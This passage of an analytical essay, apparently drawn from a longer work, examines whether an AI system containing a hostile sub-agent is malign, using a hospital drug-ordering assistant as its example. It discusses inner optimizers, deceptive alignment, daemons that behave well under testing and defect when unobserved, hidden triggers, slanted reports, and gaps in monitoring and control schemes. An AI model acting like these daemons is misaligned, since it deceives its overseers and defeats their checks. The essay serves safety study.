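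Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper that separates mistakes from misalignment, doubted that parts would behave like this. In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the online version of this argument by abramdemski and Garrabrant, he wrote that it seemed to assume that every sub-agent tries to optimize long-term goals. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. Shah gave the example of writing a post. He aims to write a good one and typically doesn't think about his overall goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or make each sentence as informative as possible. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that an unfamiliar strategy might make him consult his overall goals, or that the subgoal might include a time limit.

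Garrabrant's remarks in that discussion partly support Shah. Another reader had asked how a subsystem meant to form accurate beliefs could become too strong. Garrabrant described one that makes its map of the world slightly wrong to trick the rest of the system into giving it more control. It then uses that control to make the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction.

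In the same thread, the commenter nostalgebraist objected that engineers can often contain a part by restricting what it can output. One model that nostalgebraist had worked on only chose which items to show a user. Nostalgebraist thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI took over that job under the same restriction. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's preference for treating containment as a last resort, at least where a part's outputs can do little harm. The challenge is weaker for the hospital's forecaster, which outputs only numbers, because a wrong number at a critical time could leave a ward without an antibiotic.

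Shah's limits are easiest to impose on parts that somebody designs. Demski and Garrabrant accepted that such parts might not be very hard to align, and worried more about parts that nobody designed. At some point people no longer know how to divide a problem, so they search a large space of possible solutions, and the solution they find may be an inner optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant expected powerful inner optimizers to have an incentive to become agents. Training might happen to give these optimizers time limits and ordinary habits, but no designer would have made sure of it. Their example is evolution, which makes the possibility credible but doesn't show how often training will produce hostile parts.

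A part also doesn't need a long-term goal to be hostile. The tenth agent in the hospital's team may have no goal beyond tonight's order. Shah's comment gives some reason to expect fewer or less ambitious hostile parts, but it doesn't make that agent's slanted reports any more acceptable.

### A thousand agents

Even rare hostility becomes likely in a large enough system. Suppose that a chain of hospitals runs 1,000 agents, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is

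$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one is hostile is above 99.99%. To bring that chance down to 1% for 1,000 agents, the developers would have to reduce each agent's chance of being hostile to about one in 100,000. If one hostile agent were enough to make a system malign, most large systems built from agents like these would count as malign, including many that order drugs well.

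The figure is also a problem for the idea that safeguards should be backups. If a system will probably contain a hostile agent, its designers have to plan for one, and checks between agents become part of normal operation.

A defender of the strict view can accept all this and still call each hostile agent a design failure. The 63% chance of at least one hostile agent is then a reason for the developers to improve the agents or use fewer of them, and to look for the hostile one that is probably there. The defender can also cite Demski and Garrabrant, who allowed an exception when designers can give a strong explanation of why the other parts can outsmart a hostile one. Designers may have such an explanation for a lone hostile agent among 999 honest ones of equal ability, because it may be so easy to catch. People who face one AI far more capable than themselves have no such explanation, and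 Yudkowsky wrote his principle with very advanced AI in mind. Neither reply supports the claim that the whole system is malign, since that label would apply equally to a system with one hostile agent and a system with a thousand.

The calculation depends heavily on the agents being independent, which they may not be if they are copies of one model. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers this problem using copies of himself. He supposes he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million, and he thinks a large group of sufficiently corrigible agents is very unlikely to have more than one incorrigible member. At his rate, the chance that two or more of 1,000 independent copies feel the urge on a given day is about one in two million. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of feeling it that day, the figure would be about 26%. But he warns that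 some situations would affect every copy in the same way. A clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group would also persuade any other copy that saw it.

In the extreme case, the 1,000 agents are either all honest or all hostile, and the chance that they are hostile is 0.1%. The expected number of hostile agents is still one, as it was when the agents were independent, but the chance of having any hostile agent has fallen from 63% to 0.1%. If the agents are hostile, however, no honest agent is left to notice, and a majority vote would only confirm the bad order. A hospital that cared most about avoiding a disaster could reasonably choose the independent agents, even though that system would fail the strict standard 632 times as often.

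## Views that replace the yes-or-no verdict

Under the strict standard, the verdict depends only on whether a hostile part is present, not on how much that part can do. Remarks by several researchers suggest other ways of judging such a system.

### A well-meaning human with a dangerous oracle

In the online discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment, Dai described a system with two components. One imitates a human who wants to help the operator, and the other is an oracle, a superintelligent program that answers questions. The imitated human isn't very careful and asks a question that makes the oracle optimize for a terrible goal, which in most cases destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

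Shah called it a failure of competence, because the imitated human didn't want the world destroyed and didn't foresee it. Dai objected that once the oracle starts working, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the operator wants. Shah replied that he had been thinking only of the imitated human. He didn't think the human and the oracle together had a single motivation, though if pressed he would say that the combined system failed on motivation.

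Christiano thought that "trying", if the concept is useful at all, applies to a system of many agents as well as it does to one. In his view, the oracle isn't aligned when it receives a question that sets off malign optimization, and the combined system isn't aligned when the human would ask such a question. He added that agents who have reached an efficient compromise can be trying to do one thing together, while a less coherent system may be trying to do many. Shah roughly agreed, and now thought that people can say such a system isn't intent-aligned even if they can't name one thing it is trying to do.

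This case is much closer to the hospital than the window was, and here Christiano did not excuse the whole system because one component meant well. But Dai noticed that his answer makes alignment depend on the situation as well as the system. Dai asked when anyone could then call the AI itself aligned, and suggested that it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep it out of the bad situations, an expectation that comes in degrees.

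### Judging by control

One could say that a system is malign to the extent that its hostile part determines what it does. Nobody has defended this view by name, but one can reconstruct it from Christiano's answer to Dai, his work on making unreliable agents reliable, and a discussion of hierarchical agency (the study of how agents combine into larger agents).

To measure control, compare the hospital assistant with a version of itself in which the hostile part shares the pharmacist's aims and is otherwise just as capable. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$, and let $c(s)$ be the probability that the two versions would send different orders in it. The hostile part's control is then

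$$C = \sum_s p(s)\,c(s).$$

Suppose the planner finds two equally good orders on 200 nights out of 1,000, and its own aim changes the choice on half of those nights. The planner's control is then 0.1. If the hostile agent in the team changes five orders in 1,000, its control is only 0.005. But those five orders may all be for antibiotics, so the pharmacist would also want to weight each changed order by the harm it does.

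An agent's place in a hierarchy is a poor guide to how much it controls. In the discussion of hierarchical agency, a critic asked if the key question was simply whether the agents at the top are aligned. A proponent answered that a larger agent need not be more powerful than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has little agency of its own. Similarly, the hospital assistant contains the planner, but the planner may decide nearly everything the assistant does.

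The critic also doubted that AI systems will have parts of this kind. The critic thought that even the human mind is poorly modelled as several agents, and that the components of the first generally intelligent AI will differ in their abilities and tendencies but won't be much like agents. If so, people could still measure how much a skewed component affects the whole, but would seldom have reason to call it hostile.

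Control also depends on how a system combines its parts' answers. Suppose an order depends on ten decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of being malign, and one malign decision spoils it. About 9.6% of orders will then go wrong. Christiano wanted to build strong systems out of many weak agents, so he proposed reliability amplification to counteract this problem. It combines several answers so that the whole fails less often than any one agent.

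The simplest method is a majority vote. If three members each give a malign answer 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two do so is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. If the members always fail together, the vote is still malign 1% of the time, and the hospital has paid for three agents to get the reliability of one.

Real failures may be partly correlated. Suppose each member still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects all three. The vote then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as if the failures were independent. Adding members won't help much, because even a hundred members would all fail in the 0.1% of cases with a shared cause.

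Suppose three members vote between a right order and a wrong one. One is hostile and always votes for the wrong order. The other two are honest, but each makes an independent mistake 1% of the time. The wrong order wins whenever at least one honest member makes a mistake, which happens 1.99% of the time. So the hostile member holds a third of the votes but changes only about 2% of the results. Because it needs an honest member's mistake to change a result, the hospital could reduce its influence by making the honest members more accurate, even without finding the hostile one.

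However, a hostile part may have more control than it uses. If the planner follows the pharmacist's wishes on 999 nights and its own aim on one, its measured control is 0.1%. That is less than the outvoted agent's 2%, but the planner's figure is low only because of its own choices. The outvoted agent can't increase its control, because the other two members outvote it.

The pharmacist should therefore ask how much control a part could have if it used every opportunity. The planner's control is close to 1 because it chooses every order. The outvoted agent's is about 0.02, as long as it can't influence how the others vote. She could estimate these numbers without knowing what either part wants by replacing each with a deliberately bad component in a test and counting the orders that change. By this measure, the team is nearly benign and the assistant with the planner is not, even though the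 planner has spoiled fewer orders so far.

### Guarantees without motives

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, would rather leave motives out of the definition. In the discussion of Christiano's definition, she argued that it allows for agents that mean well but mistakenly make sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user.

Her example involves two agents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha works for a user and means well. Beta is a malicious superintelligence that runs simulations of Alpha's situation. If Alpha comes to believe that it is inside one of these simulations, Beta can influence what Alpha thinks would help the user. Alpha may then carry out an irreversible plan that serves Beta, while trying all along to do what the user wants. (Why a predictor might come to believe such a thing is a technical question about malign hypotheses.)

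Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be quite surprising, especially if developers were training the system to be corrigible. If Alpha could predict that the user would forbid the irreversible action and took it anyway, it wouldn't be corrigible and would be hard to call intent-aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict the opposite, because the user in Beta's simulation would give permission. The real user might also give permission because somebody was manipulating her, and Alpha's belief about the simulation could defeat any defences it had against manipulation.

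Kosoy also argued that intent alignment depends on how people interpret an algorithm, not only on the algorithm itself. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. A system that uses this method with bad assumptions about human behaviour may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it. Observers could describe the system either as mistaken about what the user wants or as optimizing for something unrelated. Kosoy asked where the line between these descriptions was.

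She gave the further example of an agent whose model of the world contains a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. The agent maximizes true reward, so it is always trying to do what the user wants, and anything bad it does counts as an innocent mistake. But unless its designers build in assumptions about how true reward relates to the evidence, the agent could do anything. A hospital assistant like this might order nothing but bandages, believing that the pharmacist truly wants them, and treat the pharmacist's complaints as irrelevant.

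Shah wouldn't call the badly designed inverse reinforcement learner intent-aligned, and he thought it was even more clearly not corrigible. He accepted that the judgement involves interpretation and that some cases are borderline, but he thought most would be fairly clear to someone with all the information. He also thought an interpretation can provide a lot of evidence about whether a system is safe.

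Shah's answer is reasonable for ordinary cases, but the hospital's planner is an unclear case. One observer can describe the assistant as helpful but biased in how it breaks ties, while another can say it pursues two goals. Learning more about how the planner works might not settle which description is better, because both observers could accept all the same facts about it.

Kosoy proposed to replace the question about motives with a proof about performance. Researchers would specify how the agent learns, write down their assumptions about the world, and prove that under those assumptions the agent has low subjective regret. "Subjective" means that the proof averages the agent's shortfall over a prior, a weighting of the ways the world might be. If $\zeta(w)$ is the weight of world $w$, $V^*_w$ the best achievable result there and $V_w(A)$ the result of agent $A$, the simplest version of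 such a guarantee is

$$\sum_w \zeta(w)\,[\,V^*_w - V_w(A)\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

To block Beta, Kosoy would choose a prior under which certain actions are always safe in the short term. For example, Alpha could do nothing, or ask the user questions chosen partly at random rather than optimized for their effect. The prior would exclude any hypothesis under which Alpha must act at once without asking, so Beta couldn't use one to rush Alpha into acting.

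Shah pointed out that the result now depended entirely on the assumptions about the prior, and that intent alignment would succeed too if people were allowed to choose the right prior. Kosoy answered that in that case intent alignment isn't sufficient by itself. She accepted that a regret bound can't show whether its assumptions are realistic. Deciding that takes common sense and knowledge from fields such as physics and cognitive science. The proof shows only that the assumptions are enough for the bound to hold. Having the assumptions written down still seems an advantage over judging motives, since researchers can argue about them one at a time.

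They also disagreed about how much to expect from proofs. Shah imagined an engineer who has never seen a bridge collapse from resonance, where repeated small pushes build up into a large swing, and who might therefore prove a bridge safe using a model that leaves resonance out. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the basic equations of motion, so a proof that the bridge is stable under stated limits on the outside forces would cover it even if the engineer had never thought of it. Shah trusted tests more. Kosoy agreed that tests matter but thought theory matters more as the stakes rise, because trial and error with a superintelligent AI would be too dangerous. Shah also worried that most existing mathematical guarantees come from methods that search every hypothesis, which would make the resulting systems uncompetitive.

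Shah also defended imperfect methods with an example in which someone has to say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. Shah thought the easy machine was much the better plan. It gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while someone who waits for the perfect machine and guesses if it isn't ready is right 75% of the time.

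The calculation assumes that the easy machine's errors are random. A hostile machine that saw all 21 tosses before reporting could lie only when the result was close. The margin is a single toss about 34% of the time, and one lie is then enough to reverse the answer. If 21% of runs contain one lie each, always in a close result, the machine misreports only 1% of tosses but gives the right answer just 79% of the time. An imperfect method that is worth using against faults can therefore be much less worthwhile against a hostile part with the same error rate.

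A performance guarantee has a related gap. If the loss in each world is measured from 0 to 1, an assistant that loses everything in a world with a prior weight of one in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to its average regret. A hostile part that can recognize this world could cause the disaster there, behave perfectly everywhere else, and stay within almost any practical bound. The pharmacist would need a guarantee that covers each serious situation separately, or a good reason to think that no part of the assistant can recognize the unlikely ones. Kosoy's approach doesn't require anyone to classify the part, but whoever chooses the guarantee still has to think about what a hostile part could do.

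### A composite of probability distributions

Another way to avoid assigning a single motive is to describe the system as a combination of agents and calculate what the combination does. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a mathematical theory of this kind in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Following active inference, a theory on which agents predict the outcomes they aim to bring about, they treat a high probability as a sign that the agent favours an outcome. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, because training a language model amounts to maximizing the log-probability of its training text.

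Suppose that agents $P_1, \dots, P_n$ have weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ that add up to 1. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o).$$

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities together, using the weights as exponents, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$P_{\log}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

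Linear pooling is like drawing lots to decide which agent gets its way, while logarithmic pooling is like adding up the agents' weighted utilities and choosing according to the total.

A hospital assistant might have two members, a helpful one with a weight of 0.9 and a hostile one with a weight of 0.1. A drug may arrive on time, arrive late or run out.

| | On time | Late | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
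| Helpful member | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hostile member | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Linear pool | 0.640 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.642 | 0.223 | 0.135 |

The hostile member raises the chance of a shortage from 0.10 to 0.16 under linear pooling, but only to about 0.135 under logarithmic pooling.

Logarithmic pooling protects better here because it gives every member something like a veto, which grows stronger with the member's weight. If a member with most of the weight considers an outcome almost impossible, the whole does too. Suppose the helpful member cut its probability of a shortage to one in a million and moved the difference to late delivery. Linear pooling would still make a shortage about 7% likely, because the hostile member has a tenth of the weight. Under logarithmic pooling, the chance would be about four in a million.

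The hostile member also has a veto, though a weaker one. Suppose it gives on-time delivery a chance of one in a million and moves that probability to a shortage. With the original helpful member and the same weights, logarithmic pooling cuts the chance of on-time delivery from 0.70 to 0.36 and raises the chance of a shortage to 0.24, whereas linear pooling would give 0.63 and 0.17. A member with a weight of 0.1 can therefore have more than a tenth of the control under logarithmic pooling.

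#### When the members benefit

Lee and colleagues mainly study when agents gain by joining a group. An agent gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i] > 0.$$

Linear pooling provably can't make one member better off without making another worse off. Mixing the members' distributions tends to spread the probability out, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive.

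With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling has the same limit. Suppose two agents give an outcome the probabilities $x_1 < x_2$. The pooled probability $p$ lies between them, and each agent's gain is

$$\Delta_i = (p - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

The pool moves the first agent's probability up, which hurts that agent unless $x_1$ is at least one half. It moves the second agent's probability down, which hurts that agent unless $x_2$ is at most one half. These conditions can't both hold when $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so the pool hurts at least one agent.

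With three or more outcomes, every agent can gain from pooling. Suppose two purchasing agents each give supplier A a probability of 0.6. One gives nearly all the rest to supplier B and only 0.0001 to supplier C, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, each agent's very low probability nearly rules out the other's second choice, and the logarithmic pool gives A about 98%. Both agents gain about 0.07 because the pool gives their shared first choice a higher probability than either of them does. Other agents are so incompatible that no positive weights would make them all better off.

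In the hospital example, both members lose under logarithmic pooling, the helpful one by about 0.10 and the hostile one by about 1.08. The theory counts only the members' welfare, and the pharmacist isn't a member, so these losses are not a verdict on the assistant. The two purchasing agents would gain exactly as much if supplier A were a fraud they both favoured. The members' welfare also doesn't reflect the welfare of all their own parts, since the paper proves that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its sub-agents loses.

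#### Benevolent and antagonistic personas

The theory applies more directly to hostile parts. Users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues treat "Luigi" as a benevolent persona in the pool and "Waluigi" as one whose preferences oppose Luigi's.

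Suppose, for example, that a model is the logarithmic pool of three personas: a benevolent one with weight 0.3, an antagonistic one with weight 0.1, and a neutral one with weight 0.6 that gives all outcomes the same probability. If the benevolent and antagonistic personas have the distributions of the two hospital members in the table, the best outcome is $7^{0.3-0.1}$, or about 1.48, times as likely as the worst. If developers raise the benevolent persona's weight to 0.4 but keep the ratio of these two probabilities the same, the antagonistic persona's weight has to double to 0.2 and the neutral persona's has to fall to 0.4.

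The general theorem covers small changes. If developers strengthen the benevolent persona while keeping the whole model close to where it was, other personas' weights must change to compensate. Antagonistic personas may gain weight, or other benevolent ones may lose it. The paper also states a special case in which a single antagonist must gain weight although no other persona loses any. That case can't arise, because the weights must add up to 1, so if two personas gain, another must lose.

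The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the model as a whole hardly changes. To preserve a model's abilities, developers often limit how much it changes during later training. But when they train it to be more helpful, they usually want its behaviour to change, and to the extent that it does, no hostile part has to compensate.

Another theorem shows that, within the same small limit on change, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it can reduce the chance of a bad outcome more than only strengthening the benevolent persona. The comparison leaves out any harm the antagonist might do in the meantime. Lee and colleagues also caution that the personas are components of a mathematical model and need not match anything identifiable inside a trained network. Whether real networks contain features that behave like personas has to be tested empirically.

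#### One assistant, two descriptions

No one can use the theory to determine whether an assistant contains a hostile part. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their sense is the logarithmic pool of as many different sub-agents as one likes, and that one can fix some of those sub-agents in advance. For example, an assistant with the same probabilities as the helpful member in the table (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10) can be described as that member alone. It can also be described as a pool of the hostile member, at weight 0.1, and an even more helpful member, at weight 0.9, whose probabilities are about 0.756, 0.174 and 0.070. Both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour.

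If a system were malign whenever some possible description of it included a hostile member, every system with at least two outcomes would be malign. The theory is more useful when there is other evidence about what the members are, because it can then show how a given pooling rule and set of weights change the outcome.

Even then, a distribution doesn't reveal a motive. A forecaster that gives a heparin shortage a 70% chance isn't trying to cause one, and a member that produces shortages 70% of the time may be hostile or just badly trained. A hostile member and a badly trained one would respond differently when the pharmacist corrects them, but the theory leaves out their responses because it describes a single moment with fixed distributions. To find out whether the assistant has a hostile part, somebody would have to study how it computes its orders and how training produced that computation.

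## Learned inner optimizers: a part of the network or the network itself?

Evolution is the standard example of a training process that produced a goal it did not select for. According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, natural selection favored DNA that reproduces so strongly that the DNA came to specify brains, which are themselves optimizers. At first, the goals that brains pursued also led to offspring. Once brains began to create and share ideas, their abilities grew quickly and their goals no longer reliably led to reproduction. Arbital calls an optimizer that arises this way a daemon of the earlier process, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

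Something similar might happen inside an advanced AI that heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. In Arbital's example, a daemon arises in that system with a goal that used to correlate with available memory, and it takes over the AI. To prevent this, at least one of four conditions must hold wherever optimization occurs: the optimization is too weak to create a daemon, the range of possible solutions is too limited to contain one, the AI understands the danger well enough to avoid it, or the AI creates only sub-agents that share all its goals and safety properties.

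In this story the AI comes first and has goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues thought the word "daemon" was misleading, partly because it makes people picture something humanlike. In their account, training produces a network that searches, and that network is the optimizer. If the hospital's assistant were a single network of this kind, it might have no separate, well-meaning part to excuse.

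### How training for one goal can select another

Suppose the hospital trains a network to order drugs and scores it on whether the shelves stay full at a reasonable cost. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal behind this score the base objective. Gradient descent adjusts the network to improve the score. A network that had only memorized past orders would do badly in new situations, but one that searches through possible orders and compares them could handle many of those situations. Hubinger argued on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that search is fairly simple and generalizes well, so training may find it.

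A search needs some standard for ranking the orders, and the hospital never wrote one into the network. Training can settle on any standard that has led to good orders so far. This standard is the mesa-objective. evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, an online version of part of the same work, summarize the relationship like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

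Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ its policy, which is how it chooses orders. Training scores the policy with $O_{\text{base}}$ and does not measure $O_{\text{mesa}}$. After training, the orders depend only on $O_{\text{mesa}}$.

Two different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that training rewards light. A network that maximizes button presses will press just as often as one that maximizes light. The timing of the reward shows that it is given for light, but a process that selects networks by their behaviour may not use this information.

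The wrong goal may even have an advantage. A child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, a real child avoids it without this calculation. In the same way, a network whose goal is itself something useful, such as long contracts, can spend its computation on planning instead of on working out what is useful. Many more wrong goals than right ones also fit the training data, and some of the wrong ones will be simpler to store.

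This complicates attempts to prevent inner optimizers by limiting a network's computing time. In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem*, Shah suggested that pressure towards shortcuts generally makes a network less likely to search at all, but more likely to search for the wrong thing if it does. evhub agreed, but cautioned that there may be exceptions.

None of this shows how often training produces such a network. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood and that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous inner optimizers.

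### Where the optimizer sits

Suppose first that the assistant is one network, trained from end to end, and that it chooses every order by searching for more control over purchasing. It has no equivalent of the innocent hospital director, because here the embezzler is the director. It fails Christiano's standard because it isn't trying to do what the pharmacist wants. It also fails under the strict view, and a measure of control would show that its goal controls everything. These views therefore lead to the same verdict on this network, even though they lead to different verdicts on the planner.

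However, hospitals will rarely run a network on its own. Once engineers connect it to stock records, a forecaster and a program that checks its orders, the network is again one part of a larger system. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a little agent inside the network, but their warning is about what "mesa-optimizer" means. It doesn't rule out a network in which one group of components optimizes for one goal and another group for a different one.

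If the optimizer is one module among others, as the planner is in the hospital assistant, the earlier views lead to different verdicts. On the narrow view, the assistant is excused, provided that its other components would still try to serve the pharmacist without the planner. On the strict view, the design is a failure, and under a measure of control, the planner counts heavily against the assistant.

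Christiano described a design in which engineers write the search procedure but the goal is learned. He used it as a benchmark, a powerful and possibly unsafe AI that safe designs would have to compete with. The search follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and relies on two learned networks. A policy suggests promising actions, and a value function estimates how well things will turn out. Another model predicts what the AI will observe, and a reward function learns to predict how people would score a sequence of actions and observations.

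Christiano expected trouble even if every component learned exactly what its designers intended. The search would look for observations that people score highly, and tampering with the sensors can be an easier way to get them than improving the world. Many value functions that encode the wrong goals would also fit the training data. He thought the likely result was a network with somewhat wrong goals and "an instrumental desire to appear helpful". In unfamiliar conditions, the search would use its full power to pursue the wrong goal.

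It is hard to say which part of this AI is hostile. A value function that only scores orders doesn't select any, and a search with a sound value function would serve the pharmacist. The danger comes from combining this search with this value function. In Christiano's terms, the combination fails malignly because it competently pursues an unintended goal, and he compared the outcome to a conflict between people and their AI systems. On the strict view, the engineers would be at fault for running a strong search guided by a value function they couldn't trust.

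It is harder to tell which component is in control here, because a component can influence a choice it doesn't make. Suppose there are 10,000 possible orders, and the policy passes 20 of them to the search, which ranks them perfectly. If the policy leaves out every order that would reduce its influence, the pharmacist gets the best of the 20, but the 20 are a bad selection. Kosoy's approach avoids having to assign blame, since her guarantee covers the results of the whole system, however its engineers arranged it.

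### Upstream and downstream daemons

A goal's origin also affects what the pharmacist can learn from tests. Dai pointed out to Christiano that humans lacked the computing power to plan everything from the single goal of reproducing, so evolution gave them other goals, such as eating tasty food and making friends. An efficient AI might acquire useful subgoals for the same reason and keep pursuing them after they stopped being useful. Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon.

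An upstream daemon pursues something that happened to promote the training goal. In the hospital, an upstream planner might value long contracts because they led to full shelves in the training data. A downstream daemon pursues something that achieving the training goal helps bring about, such as its own survival, so it serves the training goal as a means to that end. A downstream planner might value control over purchasing, and order well because the hospital would replace a planner that ordered badly.

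Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much easier to deal with, because people can test the AI in a wide range of situations. Suppose a long contract would leave the shelves empty in one test situation out of 100. The upstream planner takes the contract each time, so 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of exposing it. A downstream planner looks for a chance to act unnoticed. If it mistakes only one in 1,000 of those situations for a real opportunity, 300 tests have about a 0.3% chance of exposing it.

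Hubinger uses the term "deceptive alignment" for downstream cases in which the network behaves well because it has worked out that training would otherwise change its goal. He argued on AXRP that training the network continuously doesn't remove the danger. The network still has to generalize to each new situation, and later correction helps only if it hasn't already done something irreversible.

The distinction is not entirely neat. evhub and colleagues describe two cleaning robots that roughly correspond to it. One values sweeping dusty floors, so it may scatter dust to sweep it up again. The other values having dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans floors to get it until it finds the soil in a potted plant. The second robot is downstream, but a test with a potted plant would easily expose it. A downstream daemon resists testing only if it also understands that tests affect whether it can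 reach its goal.

Christiano wasn't sure the two could be separated cleanly. He thought people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A commenter objected that this wrongly suggests that the daemon's goal changes. The daemon may pursue the same goal throughout, which first improves its performance on the training goal and then harms it as the daemon optimizes harder.

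A commenter who doubted that the distinction mattered gave an example that could involve either kind of daemon. Suppose the best planner without a daemon gets 97% of orders right, and one with a daemon could get 99% right. The daemon can get 98% right, use the other 1% for its own ends, and still outperform every planner without a daemon. Another participant thought a downstream daemon would do better to get the full 99% right until it had a real opportunity. If the first commenter is right, the hospital needs to examine ordinary errors more closely as well as test unusual situations, because the planner's errors would favour its own goal.

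The distinction also affects whether the whole network counts as well-meaning. If it places good orders only as a means to a hostile goal, those orders don't make it well-meaning. An upstream network is harder to condemn in advance, because its goal does tend to fill the shelves and it may never work against the pharmacist if conditions stay as they were in training.

### Small circuits

If a downstream daemon does useful work for bad reasons, perhaps one could keep the work and remove the reasons. Christiano explored this idea in *Open question* by asking whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspected that it couldn't. A daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, and if the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could predict without that reasoning and would be unable to decide later to predict badly.

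This intuition implies that every downstream daemon contains something like a smaller, harmless solver that does the useful work. Even if this solver exists, extracting it may be impossible in practice, because the daemon's calculations may be so tangled, or even cryptographically scrambled, that no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into the smaller one. Christiano accepted, after Dai's comment, that the argument also doesn't cover upstream daemons, since a built-in subgoal can make a circuit smaller.

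In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger concluded that, under two assumptions, the smallest circuit for some natural task behaves deceptively. The first assumption is that, for some natural set of tasks, the fastest method is to run machine learning and use whatever policy it finds. The second is that the learning produces a deceptive policy for one of these tasks.

One critic doubted the premise and argued that search isn't the most efficient method for modern tasks and networks. Another noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it would apply equally to other properties of a learned policy. The proof therefore leaves open whether selecting for small circuits creates the problem or only fails to remove a problem that the learning inside the circuit creates. Christiano thought the original question had little practical importance, because almost all realistic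 training favours simple solutions rather than the fastest ones.

### Machinery that training has exercised

Christiano's argument that a malign failure has to use abilities the network already exercised in training applies more directly to real networks. He illustrated it with aliens who simulate human evolution to get a mathematician. They take some humans out of the simulation, train them on alien problems, and remove anyone who doesn't cooperate. After a few generations, every human solves every problem, and tests show nothing wrong. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

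The humans in this example would watch for a way out even while solving ordinary problems. Christiano thought a network that would fail malignly under some condition must, in some sense, be testing for that condition during training.

He gave the extreme example of a model that kills everyone if it receives a signed edict from the pope. Testers can't forge the signature, so they can't produce the input that triggers the failure. But if they could find where the model checks the signature, they could make the check pass and see what the model does.

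The argument supports looking inside networks, but the check may be very hard to find. Checking a signature takes little intelligence, and a check that always comes out negative need not affect the network's behaviour in training. Only the planning that follows has to be intelligent, and if Christiano is right, the network uses the same planning for its ordinary work. The stronger his argument is, the more the hostile part looks like a different goal, or a rarely used condition, for the planner that does everything else, rather than a second planner that somebody could remove.

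Demski replies, in effect, that nobody has an argument that rules such optimizers out. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he reasons that a rich set of possible programs will contain some malign optimizers. A powerful search keeps only the programs that score very well, but some of the malign ones will, so there is some chance of getting one. He complains that researchers were trying to refute particular stories about how inner optimizers arise, such as the comparison with evolution, when they lacked a positive reason to expect that none would arise.

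The obvious candidate for such a reason is that a malign program has to be longer, because it must store a goal and a planning method as well as a model of the world. Demski answers that a program predicting a world full of agents must describe goals and planning anyway. Adding a short piece of code may also be enough to turn any program into a treacherous one. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, since the added code would use machinery that training had already exercised.

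A preference for fast programs doesn't clearly help either. Suppose designers choose the program with the lowest value of

$$\ell + \log_2 t,$$

where $\ell$ is its length in bits and $t$ is its running time. Doubling the running time then costs as much as adding one bit. A program that finds an $n$-bit answer by trying all $2^n$ possibilities pays about $n$ for the time, which is what it would have paid to store the answer. Any faster method of search is a bargain, so the rule doesn't remove search. Designers could penalize time more heavily, but Demski notes that human brains use about the same maximum amount of processing for each output, so even a strict limit might allow humanlike intelligence. A hostile program that runs for years, such as one that directs air traffic, could also spread a forbidden calculation over its whole life.

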